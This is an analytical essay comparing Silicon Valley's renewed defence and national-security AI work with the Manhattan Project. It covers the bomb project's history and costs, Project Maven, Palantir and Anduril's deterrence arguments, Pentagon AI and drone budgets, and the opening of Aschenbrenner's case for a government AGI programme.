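# Manhattan Project comparisons in Silicon Valley's turn to defence and national-security AI

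## The wartime bomb project, and Silicon Valley's break with the Pentagon and return

The Manhattan Project was the secret United States programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the first atomic bombs. Since 2023 American technology founders, investors and officials have compared the development of advanced artificial intelligence to it. Some use the comparison to draw engineers into military work. Others want the government to direct and fund its own AI effort, usually arguing that China will otherwise build advanced AI first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, as Fang recounts in *Silicon Valley Goes To War*.

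The commission's phrase uses one of three related terms that come up often. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. Writers often treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing (Fang does so in passing), which makes it hard to tell what a proposed programme is supposed to produce.

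Politicians invoked the Manhattan Project long before AI. In the 2000s, some cited it and the Apollo Moon landings as evidence that a large enough research budget could solve the country's energy problems. A 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, found two serious differences. The bomb project had one concrete goal, while energy research had several conflicting goals. The government was also the bomb's only customer, while a new energy technology has to sell to the public.

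### The Manhattan Project

Just before Christmas 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei split in two when neutrons hit them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, so a lump of the right material could in principle explode with enormous force. Leo Szilard and other physicists who had fled Europe for the United States feared that Germany would build such a weapon. In August 1939, Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt, who set up a committee that October. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), the Energy Department's short official history, describes the next two years as a period of limited grants to university laboratories.

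The project later grew so large mostly because the uranium needed for a bomb was hard to separate. The isotope that works in a bomb, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7 per cent of the natural metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and very slightly heavier, so engineers had to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight. The other route was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor (then called a "pile"). In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which approach would succeed, so they recommended pursuing four at once, regardless of cost: three ways of separating uranium, and the pile.

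That meant building factories, and in the summer of 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over. It created the Manhattan Engineer District, named for its New York headquarters, on 13 August. On 17 September the Army gave command of the whole effort to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had moved to buy a site in Tennessee that the previous commander had hesitated over. In Gosling's judgement, the Army's arrival turned a project dominated by research scientists into a construction enterprise in which they had "a supporting role".

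Groves and his committees dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, in November 1942. They sent the remaining approaches straight to full-scale production without pilot plants, against all normal manufacturing practice. On 2 December the physicist Enrico Fermi produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. The day before, Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December.

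The project separated uranium at Oak Ridge, on 59,000 acres of Tennessee farmland, where private companies did most of the work. Stone & Webster built the plant that separated uranium with giant magnets, Tennessee Eastman ran it, and Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers made the equipment. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. In December 1943 Groves shut down the first ring of magnets because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted the coils, and the second ring did little better. The neighbouring plant, designed to separate uranium by forcing it as a gas through a fine barrier, still had no barrier that worked. Groves responded by linking the methods, so that slightly enriched uranium from one plant became the raw material of another. By the end of the war, according to Gosling's figures, the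 Oak Ridge works consumed a seventh of all the electricity generated in the country.

Hanford, in Washington State, produced the plutonium. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which opened in spring 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. Most people associate the project with Los Alamos, but the laboratory was a small part of it. Los Alamos had 6,000 residents by 1945, compared with about 75,000 at Oak Ridge, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* The gap in spending was proportionally even wider, according to the site-by-site figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

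| Spending to the end of 1945 | Millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Adding spending from 1946 brings the total to the more familiar $2.2 billion, which the Congressional Research Service converts to about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. An early estimate had put the cost at $148 million. In its peak year, the project accounted for 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output.

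The usual figure for the workforce, about 125,000, counts only the people employed at the peak. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) takes the exact number, 125,310 in June 1944, from a once-secret personnel report. Turnover was high. A fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month, some because of illness or bad conditions and some for another job. Counting everyone who ever worked on the project, Wellerstein estimates a total of roughly half a million by August 1945, or one American in 250. He assumes an average rate of turnover, and anyone hired twice would be counted twice, but the order of magnitude seems right. Many of these people learned what they had been making only when they heard on the radio that the United States had used it.

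The project tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Germany had already surrendered, and its scientists had been found to be little closer to a weapon than in 1939. Over the objections of some of the project's own scientists, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan surrendered within days. The Department of Energy's *The Atomic Bombing of Hiroshima* puts the Hiroshima explosion at 15,000 tons of TNT. It estimates that some 70,000 people died from the immediate effects and that the death toll was probably more than 100,000 by the end of the year.

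Nobody knows exactly how many people the two atomic bombs killed. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that estimates for the two cities together cluster around 110,000 and 210,000. The American military produced the lower estimate in the 1940s. Japanese and international scientists produced the higher one in the 1970s, and included commuters, Korean forced labourers and others whom the first count had missed. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two, and advises anyone who uses either number to say who produced it.

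### Silicon Valley's Cold War origins

In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the Manhattan Project ended. The federal government kept paying universities and private companies to develop weapons, as it had during the war. This money transformed places such as Santa Clara County, a district of orchards south of San Francisco that was first called Silicon Valley in 1971.

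Frederick Terman, Stanford University's dean of engineering, did much to bring the money there. After the war he won Navy funding for research on microwave tubes, which had grown out of wartime work on jamming enemy radar, and pushed students and staff to start companies with what they learned. One early result was Varian Associates, whose first major contract, in 1948, was for tubes for atomic bomb fuses, according to *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich, 2002), a history of the region's military business. Three years later a $1.5 million Defense Department loan paid for Varian's laboratory in Stanford's new industrial park. Stanford's own income from government contracts and grants rose from less than $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960.

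The aircraft maker Lockheed moved its missile division to Sunnyvale, a town in the county, in 1956. It had 200 employees there that year and 25,000 by 1964, most of them hired because of Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missile. Lockheed was the Valley's largest industrial employer for the rest of the Cold War. It also built spy satellites there, in buildings whose purpose it did not disclose.

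The chip industry began in much the same way. Eight engineers founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957, and within about a year it had a $1.5 million order for transistors for the Minuteman nuclear missile. Profits from Minuteman paid for a new manufacturing method, which allowed Fairchild's Robert Noyce to develop the integrated circuit, the ancestor of modern chips. In the early 1960s nearly all the integrated circuits made in America went into Minuteman missiles or the Apollo programme.

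Heinrich warns against treating the whole Valley as a by-product of the Cold War, because venture capital and the informal local culture also mattered. Fairchild kept some distance from its military customers. Noyce said that military money never made up more than 4 per cent of the firm's research budget, partly because officers were poor judges of research. Refusing the money also let Fairchild keep patents that the government would otherwise have claimed. Even when it depended most on the government, this part of the Valley sold to it without working under its direction. Groves's contractors had no such freedom, and this difference matters whenever someone proposes a new Manhattan Project to companies that descend from Fairchild.

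### The break

Campaigners, executives and historians give different accounts of how Silicon Valley broke with the Pentagon, and they disagree about when it happened.

Silicon Valley's break with the Pentagon may date back as far as the Vietnam War. Students at Stanford and Berkeley protested against nearby weapons work, and some activists feared that computers built to command armies would end up controlling citizens. Others in the same counterculture wanted computers for their own use. Members of the Homebrew Computer Club, a hobbyist group that first met in 1975, included the antiwar engineer Lee Felsenstein and Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple. The personal computer industry grew up partly among such hobbyists, and people in it saw themselves as the opposite of military suppliers.

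Chip makers were also moving away from the Pentagon in the same years, mainly because civilian demand was growing. Census figures that Heinrich reproduces show that defence's share of American semiconductor shipments fell from 28 per cent in 1967 to 6 per cent in 1973. Military orders fell by about a third over that period, while total shipments more than tripled as calculators, cars and digital watches began to use chips. The military became a minor customer of an industry it had helped to start, though its share recovered to about 12 per cent by 1977. In 2000 a venture capitalist who had worked in the Valley since 1963 told the New York Times that government had never had a role in it.

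Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, dates the break later. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies, spy agencies and police, and Sankar traces what he calls the "Great Schism" to a Pentagon dinner in the autumn of 1993 that became known as the Last Supper. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts how William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, warned about two dozen executives of weapons companies that the end of the Cold War had brought spending down to a new low plateau. Companies merged to survive, and over about two decades the industry shrank from more than 75 firms by the Bulletin's count, or more than 50 by Fang's, to five large prime contractors: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. These five now receive about a third of the money that the Pentagon commits to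 contracts each year.

This account explains well why so few companies make American weapons, but it works less well for Silicon Valley. The chip makers had lived mainly on civilian sales for two decades before the dinner, and Perry, who delivered the warning, came from the Valley's own defence business, having founded an electronic reconnaissance firm in Sunnyvale in 1964. The cuts of the 1990s did weaken the companies that still linked the Valley to the Pentagon. Watkins-Johnson, a Stanford offshoot that made electronic warfare equipment, tried to move into machinery for chip factories but gave up because it did not know how to market to commercial customers. Lockheed wanted to sell satellite photographs commercially, but the government refused it a licence for fear of giving away spy technology.

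The new companies that followed sold to consumers. Sharon Weinberger, who edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Silicon Valley was never pacifist; it just followed the customers* (2026) that technology bosses' distance from the Pentagon had little to do with politics. The largest market was global, and from the 2000s it included more than a billion people in China. "Beijing should be another Silicon Valley," the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said in 2013. Companies that hoped to do business in China had good reason not to look like part of the American military.

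Also in 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed how extensively the National Security Agency collected data from the internet. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says the government had hacked technology companies to spy on its own citizens, and that the revelations set the Valley against Washington. Fang reads the same documents as proof that the companies were complicit in surveillance. The documents contained evidence for both readings, but the companies had customers abroad to reassure, and they publicly defended privacy. A few years later, Apple refused to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone for the FBI.

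Intel and Oracle kept their defence business throughout Silicon Valley's break with the Pentagon, and Google and Microsoft pursued military and intelligence contracts while saying little about them. But the work had lost standing, and engineers with a choice of employers tended to regard it as backward and faintly shameful.

### Project Maven

In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images. They argued that "Google should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and adopted AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

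The protest is hard to reconcile with Weinberger's thesis that markets explain everything, at least if the thesis covers staff as well as executives. Google's managers wanted the work, but its employees did not, and they were scarce and expensive enough for their refusal to matter. Executives who now want to bring the industry back to defence therefore have to persuade their engineers as well as the Pentagon, since a contract is of limited use if the engineers will not carry it out.

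The protest did not stop the technology, however, and Maven continued without Google. Palantir now supplies its central software, the Maven Smart System, which gives commanders a picture of the battlefield and helps them recognise targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the system was in use across the department. The Pentagon has also made it a "program of record", a status that brings long-term funding.

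### The return

The Pentagon had begun courting the Valley before the Maven dispute. In 2015 it opened an office in Mountain View, near Google's headquarters, to find commercial technology with military uses and buy it faster than the normal rules allowed. Two years later Palmer Luckey, who had made a fortune from virtual-reality headsets, started the weapons company Anduril. One of its backers was Founders Fund, the venture firm of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, which had just dropped its ban on weapons investments. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, young companies were able to try out their products in the war.

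From 2024 the better-known names followed, in quick succession:

- Early 2024: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted from its usage policies a ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare".
- August 2024: Y Combinator, the start-up investor behind Airbnb and Reddit, backed a weapons company for the first time. The company, Ares Industries, plans cheap anti-ship missiles for a possible war over Taiwan.
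- February 2025: Google withdrew its 2018 promise on weapons, explaining that "democracies should lead in AI development".
- June 2025: OpenAI won a $200 million Defense Department contract, and its competitor Anthropic announced a version of its Claude models for defence and intelligence agencies.
- June 2025: the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, and Kevin Weil and Bob McGrew, both of whom have worked at OpenAI.

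Detachment 201, the unit that the four men joined, had been Sankar's idea. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Was Woke. Now They Want Blood* quotes him as writing that such an open alignment with the military would have been "unthinkable" a decade earlier.

Sankar describes the return as a change of heart, with Palantir as the forerunner, while Weinberger thinks it happened because China closed its market to many American technology companies and the Pentagon became one of the world's largest buyers of AI. The timing supports Weinberger's account. So, unexpectedly, does a 2024 remark by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, that the Valley had changed partly because people realised they would make no money in China. But the account fits Palantir badly, because the company sold to the security agencies for years while the rest of the Valley looked down on the business, and it did not make a profit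 until 2022. Karp's larger complaint is that the country's best engineers have spent their careers on delivery apps when they could have strengthened its defences. He is appealing to the kind of people who signed the Maven protest.

Google, at least, has fully reversed its break with the Pentagon. In 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

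## The founders' case: AI weapons as this century's deterrent

In July 2023, while Christopher Nolan's film about Oppenheimer was in cinemas, Alex Karp appealed to engineers in a New York Times essay called "Our Oppenheimer Moment". Karp (2023) argued that the United States should build AI weapons and reject calls to stop. He returned to the subject in a book, *The Technological Republic*, which he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. In an adapted extract published in February 2025 by The Free Press, an online publication, Karp and Zamiska ask outright for "a new Manhattan Project".

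They argue for deterrence, or preventing an attack by making the consequences too severe for the attacker. They think the atomic bomb did this in the last century and that AI weapons will do it in this one. Other founders and investors in defence tech (newer, mostly venture-funded firms that sell software, drones and AI to the military) want similar weapons, but they don't all give Karp's reasons.

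### Karp's argument

The argument starts from the long peace between great powers. Karp and Zamiska write that the world has gone "nearly a century" without a military conflict between them (it has been about eighty years since 1945), and that American military supremacy helped keep the peace. They say it would be unreasonable to credit the bomb alone.

They then claim that software is taking the bomb's place. They predict that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become "accessories" to AI, and that swarms of drones will soon find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. Karp's 2023 essay takes the underlying theory from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1960s that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", and Karp expects that power to come from software.

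Karp says America's adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates" about whether AI weapons are a good idea, and "will proceed." If he is right, American restraint can affect only who has these weapons, not whether they exist. This is why he rejected the 2023 open letter, with more than 33,000 signatures, that asked developers to stop work on more advanced AI for six months. He did call worries about the dangers "not unjustified" and wanted barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, air traffic control, or defence and intelligence networks. He didn't say how much independence this would leave an AI weapon, which has to work with a defence network to be of much use.

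Karp complains that many software engineers will improve the placement of advertisements but "will not build software for the U.S. Marines". He cites the Maven protest and the Microsoft employees who objected in 2019 to an Army contract for headsets. (Microsoft kept the contract, and Anduril took it over in February 2025.) He argues that these engineers owe their fortunes to a country whose protection made their careers possible, and that they have not met their obligation to it.

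Karp opens the essay with Oppenheimer's explanation, given to a government panel, of how the bomb came to exist. When you see something "technically sweet", Oppenheimer said, you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. Karp offers this as a sign of the physicist's "bias toward action and inquiry". He also acknowledges Oppenheimer's regret, quoting his admission that the bomb's makers had "known sin".

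Still, the remark fits badly with the rest of his case. Karp's argument depends on someone else building the weapon, but technical sweetness is a reason to build it regardless. The remark is also an odd one to present to engineers who have doubts. Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists argued about what to do with the bomb, and the government dropped it over their objections. An engineer might reasonably conclude that it is better to argue before the technical success, as Google's employees did.

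### The $1.8 billion

As their main evidence that Washington was neglecting AI, Karp and Zamiska write that the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2 per cent of a proposed defence budget of $886 billion. The arithmetic is right, but the $1.8 billion is a narrow count. The news article they link to has a headline figure of more than $3 billion, because it counts AI together with joint command and control, the effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. Even the larger figure is under half of one per cent of the proposed budget, so their point holds for 2024 either way.

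It doesn't hold now. The Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025, wants $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that $58.5 billion of this, or about 4 per cent, is for AI and joint command and control. That includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that the department would build over several years.

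The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists drones under separate headings, with $53.6 billion for what it calls drone dominance and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. A year earlier, the department sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests drones with the companies that make them, would rise from $226 million to as much as $54.6 billion.

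But Congress has to agree. Most of the group's money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, outside the normal annual spending bills (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). The annual bill that Senate appropriators drafted in November 2026 provides far less, with $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

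| Budget year | What the money is for | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, request | AI, as Karp and Zamiska count it | 1.8 |
| 2024, request | AI and joint command and control | more than 3 |
| 2026, request | Autonomous systems | 13.4 |
| 2027, request | AI and joint command and control | 58.5 |
| 2027, request | Drone dominance | 53.6 |
| 2027, request | Other autonomous and remotely operated systems | 20.6 |
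| 2027, request | Nuclear forces | 71.4 |
| 2027, Senate draft | Drones and counter-drone systems | 6.2 |

The headings may overlap, so adding them up could count some money twice. The request for AI with joint command and control, the closest like-for-like comparison, has grown between fifteen and twenty times in three years, although much of the new money would cover several years. Karp's complaint no longer applies to what the Pentagon requests, though it may still apply to what Congress is willing to approve.

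### What the "new Manhattan Project" would be

In their introduction to the extract, the Free Press's editors describe the new Manhattan Project as "a collaboration between our government and our technology sector". Karp and Zamiska give a more specific aim in the book, in a passage that the extract cuts short. They want to "retain exclusive control of the most sophisticated forms of AI for the battlefield", by which they mean targeting systems and swarms of drones and robots. William Hartung, a critic of military spending at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a think tank, quotes the passage in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty* (2025) and dismisses exclusive control as a dream.

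Under the proposal in the extract, companies would build the weapons and the government would buy them. There is no state laboratory, no equivalent of Groves and no deadline, and AGI is not a target. Karp did mention in 2023 that some researchers had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in chatbot models, but he was explaining why people found the models unsettling. By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project" to race to AGI.

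Karp illustrates the partnership he wants by quoting Einstein and Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, which asked for "permanent contact" between the administration and the physicists. For two years that contact produced little beyond small research grants. The partnership Karp describes is closer to the arrangement that came before the Manhattan Project than to the project itself.

This may not matter much for the weapons he has in mind. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said when he presented the 2027 request that the drone money was "all going into existing systems and technologies", according to DefenseScoop. No supplier could have sold the government an atomic bomb in 1942, so it had to build plants like Oak Ridge. A government that can buy what it needs has less reason to do that. But then invoking the Manhattan Project seems to add little beyond urgency and prestige.

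### Other founders, other precedents

Karp's account of the Manhattan Project is mostly about scientists. He even credits Oppenheimer's laboratory in New Mexico with working out how to purify uranium, though factories in Tennessee took on the huge task of separating it. That emphasis suits someone trying to recruit engineers. His colleague Shyam Sankar is more interested in the factories.

Sankar published *The Defense Reformation*, a list of 18 theses modelled on Martin Luther's, in October 2024 and attached it to his evidence to a Senate committee three months later. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Sankar (2025) argues that the United States has "lost deterrence" because it can no longer make weapons quickly. He says the fighting in Ukraine used up ten years' worth of production in ten weeks. He concludes that "the flow of mass production is the deterrent" and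 that a stockpile of missiles counts for little.

Industrial production in the Second World War supports this argument better than the atomic bomb does. Sankar cites Pontiac, a car maker that had no stock of anti-aircraft guns to sell but became the leading manufacturer of one type and greatly cut the time needed to make each gun. He also cites the Cold War, when Chrysler made cars and missiles and the cereal company General Mills made artillery. By his figures, companies that specialise in defence took 6 per cent of defence spending before the Berlin Wall fell and take 86 per cent now. He wants commercial companies to return to defence work.

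Sankar blames their departure on monopsony, a market with a single buyer. As the only customer, the Pentagon can overload suppliers with requirements and pay them for their costs instead of their results. Yet one of his theses praises Groves for seeing a programme through to the end, and Groves ran about as pure a monopsony as American industry has known. Sankar could fairly answer that Groves had a war, one clear goal and permission to try several methods at once. Even so, the Manhattan Project is evidence that a single buyer can get results, and Sankar's diagnosis barely allows for that. In *The War Over Defense Tech*, Susannah Glickman (2025) makes a related complaint, that Palantir and Anduril are threatening the foundations of American industrial policy even as they call for its revival.

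Sankar's 2026 book *Mobilize*, written with his Palantir colleague Madeline Hart, turns the theses into a call to rebuild American manufacturing to "stop World War III". Discussing the book with reporters, he asked why American companies had become "so disinterested in freedom and so exclusively invested in prosperity", according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026). He added that it was in the national interest for AI companies to work with the Pentagon.

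Anduril's slogan is "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy", after the wartime drive to arm the United States and its allies. But Brian Schimpf, the company's chief executive, ruled out "massive new government organizations, unconstrained resource allocations, or centralized industrial policy" in his testimony to a House subcommittee (*Statement of Brian Schimpf*, 2023). Those words fairly describe the Manhattan Project. Schimpf wanted the Pentagon to hold frequent, ruthless competitions that end in large orders for small autonomous systems that a company can produce in quantity within 18 to 24 months. An earlier statement of Anduril's mission, reproduced in part in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022), traced the Pentagon's procurement problems to the rules that Robert McNamara brought from Ford in the early 1960s. The war years appeal to Anduril partly because they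 predate those rules.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) lists the Manhattan Project among great American achievements on its web page *American Dynamism*, along with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the Moon landing and the iPhone. American Dynamism is the firm's name for its investments in companies that "support the national interest", in defence and in fields such as housing and education. Katherine Boyle, who wrote the original case for it, insists that it is a strategy, not a marketing gimmick. In *How to Win the Fight for America*, Boyle (2023) writes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that defence technology was more than a subject for theoretical debate.

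Christian Keil, a partner at the firm, calls AI "the new national project" in *American credulity, American dynamism* (2026) and compares it to the bomb, Apollo and the early internet. In each case, he argues, Americans spent heavily on something that might not have worked. NASA took 4.4 per cent of the federal budget at its peak in 1966, and between 1997 and 2001 the country spent an average of 1.1 per cent of its output on the internet. A venture capitalist has obvious reasons to like this pattern, since the job is to fund unlikely things. But the government directed and funded the bomb and Apollo, while Keil gives much of the credit for the internet to private capital markets. Grouping the three makes AI sound like a public project without committing anyone to public control of it.

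Keil also repeats Groves's estimate that the German bomb effort involved just 30 people at its peak. He means this as praise for American boldness, but it could equally serve as a warning to anyone who is sure that the other side "will proceed".

In April 2026 Palantir condensed Karp and Zamiska's book into 22 points and posted them on X, where they had 32 million views within days. The post repeated the case for AI weapons and for Silicon Valley's "moral debt". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that it also suggested the country consider giving up its all-volunteer military so that everyone would share the risk of war, and called the postwar disarmament of Germany an overcorrection. A line about "regressive and harmful" cultures drew the most scrutiny.

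Another point was that "the atomic age is ending", which the German broadcaster DW took to mean that deterrence would rest on AI in future. Palantir posted this over a weekend, and the following Tuesday Pentagon officials briefed reporters on a budget request with $71.4 billion for nuclear forces. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* calls a modern nuclear triad (missiles on land, submarines and bombers) "the foundation of deterrence".

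### Whether drones can deter

Several properties made the bomb a good deterrent. One aircraft had destroyed a city with a single bomb. There was no practical defence, and everyone knew what the weapon did because the United States had used it twice. A country with even a few such weapons is extremely dangerous to invade if some of them can survive a surprise attack. The weapons are also hard to make, and eighty years on, only nine countries have them.

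Drones and software share very little of this. A single drone does limited damage, so the threat depends on having many. Defences exist and keep improving. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters alongside Hurst, said that drones and counter-drone weapons now evolve "in a timeframe of weeks". A lead that may vanish in weeks might win a battle, but it would do little to deter an enemy planning a war for next year.

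Software is also hard to demonstrate. Karp quotes Schelling's rule that violence has to be "anticipated" to coerce, but he ends the same essay by calling the powers of AI "far less visible" than the bomb's, which is in tension with that rule. A government can't deter an enemy with a new way of blinding its radar if the method is secret, for instance, but demonstrating it helps the enemy fix the radar.

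The low cost of drones is a further difficulty. The Wall Street Journal's *The Business of American Military Deterrence*, an article about Sankar's ideas, opens with a $2 million interceptor shooting down a $2,000 drone. The example is strong evidence that the United States has been buying the wrong things. It also means that anyone with $2,000, including militias that could never have built a nuclear weapon, can cost the United States $2 million.

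A better argument for the founders, and one that Schimpf and Sankar come closer to than Karp does, is that cheap drones could deter an attacker by making it expect to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment, where the attacker expects to suffer terribly. Nuclear weapons work mostly by punishment. A Chinese force invading Taiwan would have to cross a wide strait in ships, and if thousands of inexpensive missiles and sea drones were waiting, China's leaders might decide that too few of the ships would arrive. Deterrence of this kind requires no monopoly on the technology. It also matches the Pentagon's stated plan for China, "a strong denial defense" along the chain of islands that includes Taiwan.

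Denial achieves less than Karp promises. It protects a particular place against a particular kind of attack, and only while the supply of weapons keeps up. Sankar says that the rate of production is the deterrent and that China is now best at mass production, which would mean that China currently has the better deterrent. He would probably accept this, since it is the emergency he is describing, but it rules out any quick return to the position the United States held in 1945.

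The long peace is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it is a single stretch of history with nothing to compare it to. Hartung thinks the world avoided nuclear war as much by luck as by design. The bomb also did not stop American and Chinese soldiers from fighting each other in Korea, or save the United States from defeat in Vietnam, where the Americans had far more power to hurt than their enemy did.

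A bigger problem for Karp is that the United States had the bomb alone only until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. For nearly all of the eighty years, at least two great powers could inflict nuclear destruction. If nuclear weapons kept the peace, they probably did so because both sides were vulnerable. Karp and Zamiska want exclusive control, but only about four years of the long peace can count as evidence for that.

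Hartung points out that some Americans expected a permanent nuclear lead after 1945 too, and that China has the money and talent to join an AI arms race. Karp can reply that a capable China is why he wants to build AI weapons. That is a reason to keep up, but by giving it he would concede that exclusive control is unattainable.

Hartung's other main objection is that the Pentagon has heard such promises before, about the electronic battlefield during the Vietnam War and a shield against nuclear missiles under Ronald Reagan. General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, predicted in 1969 that the "automated battlefield" was no more than ten years away, according to the London Review of Books, whose reviewer regards Karp and Zamiska's book as a sales brochure. In Vietnam, guerrillas used decoys to fool American motion and heat sensors. This record is a good reason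 to doubt Karp's claim that AI will decide future wars. It is a weaker reason to doubt Sankar, who mainly wants to produce more weapons faster, with a car company as his model.

Even if AI weapons work, their speed could make them bad at keeping the peace, because deterrence relies on leaders having time to consider what they would lose by attacking. Hartung expects the race to strike first to push humans out of the decision, and quotes Frank Kendall, President Biden's Air Force secretary: "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." Karp bluntly told protesters at a conference in 2024, "We are the peace activists." In his essay, he calls for systems that keep the machine "subordinate to its creator", but he doesn't say how they would withstand the pressure to strike first.

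Most of these objections don't undermine Karp's narrower claim that American hesitation "will be punished". A country can lose a war for lack of drones even if drones aren't the new atomic bomb. The urgency depends on what China is building, and when Karp's essay came out, Meyer (2023) noted in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* that any "knockout evidence" on that was not public.

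### The debt

Karp has good historical grounds for saying that Silicon Valley owes something to the state, because military money paid for much of the Valley's early growth. But people ordinarily repay their country through taxes, and Karp needs a reason why engineers owe it weapons work in particular.

Karp and Zamiska write that engineers who refuse to work with the military enjoy a peace that only the military's "credible threat of force" makes possible. In effect, they accuse these engineers of free riding. This argument obliges an engineer to do the work only if it contributes to the deterrent. They describe Project Maven as analysing images to help special forces operations around the world. Someone could refuse to work on that and still believe that the country needs a deterrent, or that its nuclear submarines already provide one.

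Palantir's 2026 manifesto makes the duty fairer by extending it to everyone through national service. But unlike a conscript, who serves the state, an engineer who takes Karp's advice is likely to end up working for a company that has shareholders and chooses its own contracts. Karp acknowledged in 2023 that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", but said that its interests and the country's were "fundamentally aligned". Some former employees disagree. In 2025, thirteen of them published a letter criticising the company's work with the Trump administration.

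## The case for a government AGI programme, and what Washington built

Karp wants the government to buy weapons from AI companies, while Leopold Aschenbrenner expects it to take charge of their most important work. Aschenbrenner used to work on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that AI will matter so much to American security that Washington will end up running its development from a secure location, much as it did with the atomic bomb, in an effort he calls "The Project".

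Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that the 165-page essay relies on "lots of speculation and projection". By the time the essay came out, Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he also had a financial interest in the subject.

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could set one up. Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a much wider public. Five months later a congressional commission recommended something similar, and a year after that President Trump launched a programme that he compared to the Manhattan Project. His programme differs from both Aschenbrenner's prediction and the commission's recommendation.

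### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner begins by extrapolating from recent trends. He estimated that the computing power used for the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms added roughly another threefold gain each year. He also expected gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot tools so that it can carry out a job as well as answer questions. If these trends held, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

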